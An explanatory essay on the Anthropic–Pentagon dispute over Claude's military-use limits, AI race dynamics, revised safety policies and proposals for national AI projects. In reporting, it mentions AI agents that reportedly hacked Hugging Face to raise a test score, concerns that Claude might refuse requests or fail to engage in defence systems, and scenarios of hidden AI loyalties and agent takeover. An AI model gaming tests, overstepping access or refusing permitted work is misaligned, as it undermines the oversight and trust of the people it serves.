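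The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in section 4713 as meaning to arrange, operate or control. Under that reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks, whatever its motive. The majority relied on times Claude had refused government requests and on the disagreement over the overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

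The majority agreed that the department had skipped the notice section 4713 normally requires, but called the error harmless because notice would not have changed Hegseth's decision. A supplier will find that hard to disprove, since an official who has publicly committed to a decision can nearly always say he would have made it anyway. According to the analysis on Mondaq, suppliers will struggle to overturn an exclusion on procedural grounds alone.

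The different wording explains why one designation could be lawful and the other unlawful, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech, since the same First Amendment applied in both cases. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, while the majority concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin's view better fits the public announcements of 27 February, which were full of complaints about ideology and arrogance. The majority was reviewing a narrower measure, and a department that wanted only to remove Claude from its own contracts could have had an ordinary commercial reason.

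### The dissent and the next steps

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, whereas Anthropic was an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's decision, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". A Republican president appointed Henderson, so the judges did not simply split by party.

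Her objection also applies to other AI companies. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The majority's definition of manipulation could therefore cover all of these developers. An official would still have to find that excluding a company was necessary for national security, but the majority was willing to defer to that judgment.

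On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's safeguards, that the ruling conflicts with earlier due process cases, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court does not appear to have decided yet. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction was also still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

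For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts but cannot enforce the wider boycott. According to Mondaq's analysis, the ban applies to a contract only once a contracting officer has written it in. A company that builds radar software for the Pentagon might have to keep Claude out of that project, but its payroll office could still use it.

The day after Anthropic listed its shares, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms forbid weapons development and "battlefield management applications", which are much broader restrictions than the two Anthropic fought over. He may have been describing the commercial terms for defence contractors, because Anthropic says in its petition that it had agreed to drop all but two restrictions for the department itself.

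### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's, but the companies' terms still differed. The table compares the publicly known terms with the limits Anthropic refused to drop.

| Developer | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Who at the company could notice a breach |
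|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | Forbidden even where lawful | Mass surveillance forbidden even where lawful | Nobody, because it could not see the prompts |
| OpenAI | Forbidden where law or policy already requires human control | Deliberate domestic surveillance forbidden, including with purchased data | Staff with clearances, to an unknown extent |
| Google | No veto over lawful operations | No veto over lawful operations | Unclear |
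| xAI | No limit known | No limit known | Unclear |

OpenAI has published parts of its contract. The wording of Google's contract comes from press reports. In February, xAI reportedly agreed to allow all lawful uses, and no text of its agreement appears to be public.

The surveillance clauses matter most where the law is weak. Suppose an analyst buys phone locations from a data broker and asks a model to list everyone who attended a demonstration. The courts have not settled whether that requires a warrant, so a contract for all lawful uses would probably allow it. Anthropic's limit would have ruled out doing this to the population at large. OpenAI's first published terms mostly repeated existing law, but after criticism it announced a clause against deliberately tracking Americans, including with data the government has bought. That clause may go further than the law, but the word "deliberately"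 leaves room for dispute over whether it covers people whose records an agency collects while looking for someone else.

OpenAI's clause on weapons adds less, because the Pentagon's own directive does not require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules in force when it signed, which would stop the Pentagon from weakening the limit by rewriting its policy. The contract's requirement that models run only in the cloud may matter more in practice. A model in a distant data centre can't steer a drone that has lost its radio link, although it could still help choose the drone's target beforehand.

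A breach could be very hard to spot under any of these contracts. An analyst building a list of protesters could split the work into hundreds of small, harmless-looking requests to clean up addresses or match names. Anthropic's contract had clearer prohibitions, but the company would have had to rely on a whistleblower, a journalist or a lawsuit to discover a violation. OpenAI has a better chance of discovering one, because its cleared staff might notice the pattern if they can see enough of the traffic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor on the day he lost the customer, and his own contract had no technical check.

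On the day Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google asked, in their personal capacities, to file a brief supporting the company. Lin's ruling cites 38 employees from major AI companies, who warned that the penalties would discourage experts from debating how AI could cause a catastrophe. This protest was milder than the one over Project Maven, because the employees directed it at the government rather than at their own companies. OpenAI and Google still signed agreements for classified work in May.

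People with no stake in AI companies also supported Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from former service secretaries, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. A fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, filed in support of the government. The list shows that some people who have run armed forces did not see Anthropic's position as a threat to the military, though the number of briefs has no bearing on the legal merits.

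### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government has the right to decide how the military uses AI. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no vote on Anthropic's usage policy.

This argument holds whether or not Anthropic's limits are good. Suppose another supplier did a lot of business in China and for that reason refused to let its AI help defend Taiwan. Many people who applauded Anthropic would want the government to overrule that company, or at least to be able to replace it quickly. Anyone who wants suppliers to set limits has to accept that some will set bad ones.

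The department also needs to know how a system will behave in combat. An air-defence system might use an AI model to tell missiles from decoys and fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Its operators might not know whether it is a fully autonomous weapon under the contract, and might hesitate to use it even if the model worked perfectly. The model's training could also make it refuse in rare circumstances. If it wrongly refused once in every 10,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases would miss the problem about nine times in ten.

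That is a serious problem, and the department's tests of each new model before use cannot fully solve it. But it applies to any supplier's model, so it is a reason to test all of them harder and avoid depending on just one, rather than to treat Anthropic as uniquely dangerous.

The department also argued that if it only stopped buying Claude, the model would remain inside products made by its subcontractors. This is a practical concern, since a military planning tool may contain software from many companies. Lin answered that Michael's memo had never mentioned this concern, and that ordinary procurement rules already include ways to exclude a subcontractor.

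Together, these arguments make a good case for letting the Pentagon refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do. But the arguments do not justify ordering unrelated businesses to stop doing business with Anthropic, and the government stopped defending that order in court.

### The case for company limits

A company that refuses a customer's terms normally loses only the sale. It cannot negotiate freely if it also risks a label that Congress created with saboteurs in mind. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Some firms might respond by avoiding military work, which would leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

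Anthropic's defenders can also argue that the developer knows the most about how its model fails. An aircraft maker can warn against flying its helicopter in icy conditions without claiming authority over the air force. Amodei made a similar point in January, when he wrote that the proposed limits came from knowledge of "how these particular models behave".

The comparison has a weakness, because a commander can still fly the helicopter through ice in an emergency, and a contractual ban takes that choice away. But a helicopter's crew bears much of the risk of ignoring the warning, while the people an unreliable autonomous weapon might kill have no say in the decision. This difference supports a limit on weapons that lasts until the model passes an agreed test. It gives less support to a permanent ban, which would need a moral argument.

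Amodei's argument that the law lags behind AI applies mainly to surveillance. Until legislators act, a supplier's limits can cover what the law does not. In polls that spring, more people supported such limits than opposed them.

But one company's refusal may achieve little. OpenAI took over part of Anthropic's role almost immediately. Anthropic made the department spend months replacing a product it liked and forced a public argument about the two uses, but it did not prevent either one. Preventing them would require every capable supplier to keep the same limits, including those that would gain the most by dropping them.

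A company's limits also depend on who runs it. Google's promises lasted less than seven years, even though its owners stayed broadly the same. A supplier should be free to set conditions on what it sells, but the public would be unwise to rely on them as its main protection.

### Leaving the decision to Congress

A law would avoid the main objections to both sides. Elected representatives would make it, which answers the Pentagon's complaint about private vetoes, and it would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier the Pentagon chose. Congress could also write more precise rules than would fit in a short contract clause. For example, it could allow automatic defences against missiles while requiring a person to authorise attacks on people.

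Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would bar the Pentagon from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans.

*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a July hearing posted on the forum LessWrong, describes another proposal, in next year's defence bill, to stop the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. This would protect a supplier that refused, but would not limit what the Pentagon does with AI from a replacement supplier. How much this would help Anthropic would depend on which statute the bill amends, because the designation still in force rests on section 4713. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's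 large AI suppliers, which could help officials learn about failures that only a company and its customer now know about.

Negotiators were still working on the final defence authorisation act in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats will take control of the defence committees on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Adam Smith and Jack Reed will return as chairs of the House and Senate armed services committees. Democrats have promised to scrutinise the Pentagon's contracts closely, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). To pass legislation, they would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

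Congress could also make things worse from Anthropic's point of view by writing "all lawful uses" into every contract or giving the military clearer powers to compel a supplier. Legislation is also slow, while developers release new models every few months. A president might claim that some limits interfere with his powers as commander-in-chief, and courts have been reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon during a war.

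A statute would also be as hard to enforce as the contracts if only the department could see how its staff used the models. Congress would have to require the department to keep records of that use and let outside inspectors with security clearances read them.

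## How competition between developers weakens their caution

In a race dynamic, each developer is less cautious because it fears that others will overtake it. A company that stops to test its model may fall behind one that doesn't. Developers face a similar problem when they limit how their models can be used. When Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits on military use, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

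### A simple model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

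Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Its expected payoff from winning would then be just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The follower therefore gains by overtaking if

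s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d/e is 1 or more. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

When e is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower would have to cut its own to just under 0.2 to win. It would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it. If the leader were more careful and chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better for it than the 0.3 it would get by losing.

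The technology and the lead are the same in every row, so the danger rises only because the teams think worse of each other. A follower that wrongly believes the leader would abuse powerful AI will take the same risks as one that correctly believes it. A leader could therefore reduce the danger by persuading its rival that losing would be tolerable.

A bigger lead also raises the leader's safety level in the model. ChinaTalk asked Dario Amodei how he could worry about racing and still support limits on chip exports to China. He replied that the two views "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. His position fits the model if export controls only widen the lead, but they may also make China more hostile. Nobody knows the real values, but if the controls raised the lead (d) from 0.2 to 0.3 and hostility (e) from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's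 safety level would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

### More information and more teams

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know more or less about each other. The table shows the average chance of disaster under their formulas, with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
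| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams racing to build AI are safest when none of them knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team in that position gains only a small chance of winning by cutting a precaution, while a leader that can see a close rival knows it must cut corners to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger, partly because the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

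The result about information suggests that the race could speed up if companies publish how capable their AI systems are. But publication also lets outsiders check a company's claims, a benefit the model leaves out. The model's percentages are not forecasts, because it assumes a single race with a single winner, in which precautions always slow a developer down. Real customers sometimes pay more for a reliable product, so some safety work helps a company compete.

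Some evidence suggests that people behave in a similar way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round, and they chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. This result fits the model, in which the danger comes from a follower that might overtake the leader, although the participants had far less at stake than a company or a government.

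### The argument for winning first

Many people who worry about the race still want their own side to win it. Anthropic argues in an essay on US–China competition that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Companies reason in much the same way about each other. A developer that considers itself careful can argue that if it slowed down, a careless one would set the pace. The argument has four premises:

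1. Rivals will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. A rival's victory would be much worse than ours.
4. Racing improves our chance of winning by enough to justify the extra danger.

The claim that rivals will go ahead anyway is partly true. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in intelligence, although the United States and its allies have much more computing power. But rivals' speed may depend on what the leader does. If China is hurrying because America is, each country can cite the other's speed as proof that it has no choice.

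How much the winner would gain is also uncertain, because a short lead may only become decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Developers have less reason to take risks to finish first if finishing second is tolerable.

Whether a rival would be worse depends on who would suffer. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Amodei himself considers the Chinese people the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression, and argues that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries. The distinction is fair, but a government that faces few limits at home may also face few when it uses AI abroad. Companies are harder to compare. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according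 to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

Racing may not be worthwhile even if the rival is worse. Suppose that when both sides are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the winner has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If one side races, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but the chance of avoiding disaster falls to 70%, whoever wins. With an enmity of 0.5, that side values a rival's safe success half as much as its own, so being careful is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.675 to it and racing is worth 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. Racing is better only if enmity is above about 0.83, meaning the side values a rival's safe success less than a sixth as much as its own.

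Those numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect racing to add danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), note that researchers use each generation of AI to work on making AI safe. If developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to learn from each one, so they will know less about safety when AI reaches any given level of capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. It also warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

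The argument therefore holds only if the rival's success would be nearly catastrophic and racing would not greatly increase the chance of a worse catastrophe.

### Whether both sides would rather hold back

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Their position could instead be an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The table gives one side's payoff for each outcome.

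| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Race while the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Hold back while the rival races | 1 | 1 |

A promise to hold back achieves little in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating. In the assurance game, each side only needs enough confidence that the other will hold back. With these numbers, that means thinking the chance is above 50%.

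The race model falls somewhere between the two. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. Both would do better if they agreed to take every precaution, with the leader getting 1 and the follower 0.5. The leader would have no reason to cheat, since it would win anyway. But the follower could cut its safety level to just under 0.8, win, and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. An agreement would therefore depend on whether the leader could check the follower's safety level.

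### How safety commitments changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their policies on when a model is too dangerous to train or release. The table compares the old and new wording.

| Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Would not release a model it rated above medium risk | Can release a "High" capability model with strong enough safeguards, and "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
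| Anthropic, February 2026 | Would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

Fortune (2025) reported on OpenAI's earlier rule and on criticism of the new clause about rivals. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would confirm that the risks had really changed before making any adjustment, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the update came shortly after reports that the company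 had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

Anthropic's change was bigger, because its earlier policy included a promise to stop. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to "pause training" if a model in training became too capable for the company's security, until the security was good enough. But a footnote already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

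Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the rewrite as a response to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose the ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

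Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the US government had become less interested in regulation. Anthropic might also later need security that no company can achieve alone. RAND considers its highest security level, which should stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" to reach.

The company had hoped that its original policy would start a "race to the top", and it partly did, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar policies within months. But if a company drops a promise when it becomes hard to keep, outsiders have less reason to rely on its next one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, treats the change as a matter of trust for this reason. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the new policy and was not at Anthropic when it made the original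 commitments, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound for one company considered alone, but every developer can use it. If they all refuse to pause unless the others do, none will pause, even if they all think they should.

The new policy does contain promises that depend on competitors' behaviour. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe. If all the competitors that have or will soon have such models can make a strong case for their safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions. Both promises make sense in an assurance game, and the first resembles a leader in the race model using a large lead to be careful. But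 Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether either situation applies, and it drops the promise to delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

A developer that weakens its written commitments may still act cautiously. Anthropic says it will keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and its new policy requires regular public reports on risk. OpenAI took a precaution in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents hacked Hugging Face to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. Preliminary evidence of Astra's hacking ability also influenced the decision, according to OpenAI's *Pacing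 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A leading company can therefore slow down on its own for a time, but OpenAI did so after a public embarrassment, and within weeks it was planning Astra's release.

### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked for help in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

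The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI endorsed the aim, saying that the world would need to pace AI development "at some point in the future", according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had argued in June that such tools matter because, although more time would probably be good, everyone could be less safe "if a slowdown simply lets the least cautious actors catch up", according to BizPac Review's *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development* (2026).

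Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Amodei wanted developers to slow improvements in their models whenever safeguards could not keep up. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. In 2023 he had seen little sense in slowing down, because models then could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He now warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct swarms of agents that could take over large parts of the internet.

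Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all supported him. Altman also agreed to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. If these leaders mean what they say, the companies are closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing in public is easy, so it is weak evidence that they mean it. The commitment to admit evaluators is better evidence, because outsiders can see whether a company keeps it.

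President Trump rejected the call the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He later wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that Trump thought winning would help address the risks. It would help only if the United States used its lead to take more precautions, and Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation without saying what it should be.

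Trump's position may not reflect what most Americans want. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought it highly important to compete with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

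China's public position is more cooperative, but it is not an offer to slow down. Mejor Informado's *Trump ignora llamados a frenar la IA* reports that President Xi Jinping called for more international collaboration and open-source AI at a September summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi, and mentioned a proposal for a global pact on AI governance. Xi may be sincere, but these proposals also suit a country that is behind. Open models help followers catch up, and developers cannot withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. A pact would mean more if it let each side check the other's largest training projects, since the race model suggests that a follower has the most to gain by cheating.

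### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown want to protect their own position. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, said that Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies could use regulation to hold back newer rivals, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. A slowdown could indeed make it harder for others to overtake the leader. Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which one developer trains a model on the output of another's (Willison, 2026). A crackdown would protect Anthropic's business as well as make dangerous abilities harder to copy.

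Amodei's defenders reply that he held his view before it became profitable. Ojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, points out that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and continued as Anthropic caught up. This is good evidence that he supports safety rules, but weaker evidence that he supports a slowdown, since he opposed one in 2023. Anthropic also later told investors that it planned to use AI to build better AI, which is hard to reconcile with slowing down unless its competitors do too.

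Anthropic also answers that rules can exempt small companies. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, for example, apply some provisions only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. But according to Lawfare, startups dispute that such exemptions spare them extra work. They may be right, because a large customer could demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

People who play down the risks of AI have interests too. Jensen Huang, who dismisses the risks as overblown, runs Nvidia, which designs the chips that developers need to go faster. These interests don't prove that either Huang or Amodei is wrong.

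Sacks also told the companies to slow down on their own if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that they don't need permission, as OpenAI's pause in August shows. But a company cannot make its competitors slow down too, and the companies wanted the government's help with that. Sacks added that the companies were worried about product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. They may well be, but the threat of such claims is supposed to make companies more careful.

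## Private companies, a state project or an international body

Merging AI companies into a single project, run by one government or by several together, could end the race between them. Fewer developers would have a reason to cut corners, but one organisation would have more power than any AI company has now. The table compares these two arrangements with two that keep private developers.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who approves training and use | Who can stop it | What happens if the controller turns bad |
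|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing private firms | Each developer | Each developer, within the law | Its managers and board, or a court | Rivals have similar AI, and the state can prosecute if it finds out |
| Firms under close state direction | Developers, with copies on government networks | Developers and officials | Either side, though officials can compel a firm | A firm can resist a bad government and a government can replace a bad firm, unless they collude |
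| One national project | The state or its contractors | The head of government and senior officials | The same people, or the legislature and courts | Nobody else in the country has similar AI |
| International body | Member states, perhaps in encrypted parts | Members, by vote | Members, under a treaty | Other members can object, but the country hosting the computers may seize them |

American developers are somewhere between the top two rows. They decide what to train, but the government runs their models on classified networks, and the defense secretary has threatened to compel one developer to supply the government.

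### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He thought the leading developers, cloud companies and government would probably form a joint venture, with the companies working for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to spend trillions on chips and power. Companies could sell civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

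His main argument is that no private company could stop China's intelligence services from stealing model weights if they made it their top priority. Protecting the weights would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff, guarded data centres and help from American intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case and says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly already penetrated every American frontier developer.

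Aschenbrenner also argues that a national project would be faster. It could pool the country's best researchers and chips, and use part of its lead over China to solve safety problems. He expects a chaotic year in which leaders must decide, on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run while a rival catches up. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions, though he is not confident a government would cope well either.

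His third argument is that elected governments should command superintelligence, as they command the armed forces in democracies, because he thinks it will be the most powerful weapon of all. He would rather rely on courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders than on a "random CEO". He says company safeguards failed the first time anyone tested them, apparently referring to OpenAI's board crisis.

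This last argument is incomplete, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusals Aschenbrenner counts on to restrain a president. He warns of the same problem in companies in a footnote, where he says the head of an AI company could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them. He suggests some safeguards, including Senate confirmation for the project's leaders. He also notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

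Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been more accurate on computing and energy than on politics. The US government has made commercial deals and loosened export controls instead of imposing the security crackdown he expected. No merger of the leading developers has been announced, although his deadline for one has not passed.

### One project or several

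Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by contrast, tentatively concludes that merging Western artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects into one would probably do more harm than good, but it calls the question very uncertain.

A merger would end most racing between Western companies, but also the competition that leads them to look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead, and in the race model a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. If Congress had paid for the project to beat China, the project's leaders would also find it politically hard to pause, even with a long lead.

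A single project would give spies fewer targets than several companies would. Suppose a foreign service has a 20% chance each year of stealing the model weights from each of four companies, and the four risks are independent. Its chance of stealing from at least one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. One well-guarded project could surely do better than that, even if it attracted more spies. But the government could also help all four companies improve their security. If it cut each company's risk to 5%, the combined risk would fall to about 19%, and a single project would be safer only if its own risk were lower than that. Forethought thinks the government could protect several developers, but says its researchers are not security experts.

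Forethought's biggest worry about a single project is the concentration of power. No rival would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing at the project, which would make it easier to hide a secret loyalty in its AI. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, because it would have no competitors to lose customers to, so everyone outside it would have weaker AI. Designers could require the project to share access and accept oversight, but Forethought asks what would stop it from ignoring those rules once it had enormous power.

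Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its researchers' estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) is below 10%. Someone who put that chance at 50% might accept a higher risk of dictatorship to get a project that could pause development.

Aschenbrenner's supporters often reply that a single project is inevitable, so people should concentrate on designing it well. Rising costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. If a training run costs $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two developers that split the market evenly can each make a profit.

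Forethought also describes compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could keep developing models as they do now, but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. Either arrangement would keep some competition while putting the most dangerous step under common control.

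### Sabotage by rivals

Rival states might also try to sabotage a national project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would not wait while the United States built superintelligence, because the United States could use it to dominate China or lose control of it and endanger China too. China would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one.

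They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and in the worst case fire missiles. Building a secret laboratory in the desert would not prevent this, because satellites could see it and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. Data centres deep underground could take three to five times as long to build.

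In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that such threats would keep the peace. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. He also expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, leaving no obvious moment to attack. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and the risk of starting a war by mistake would be high.

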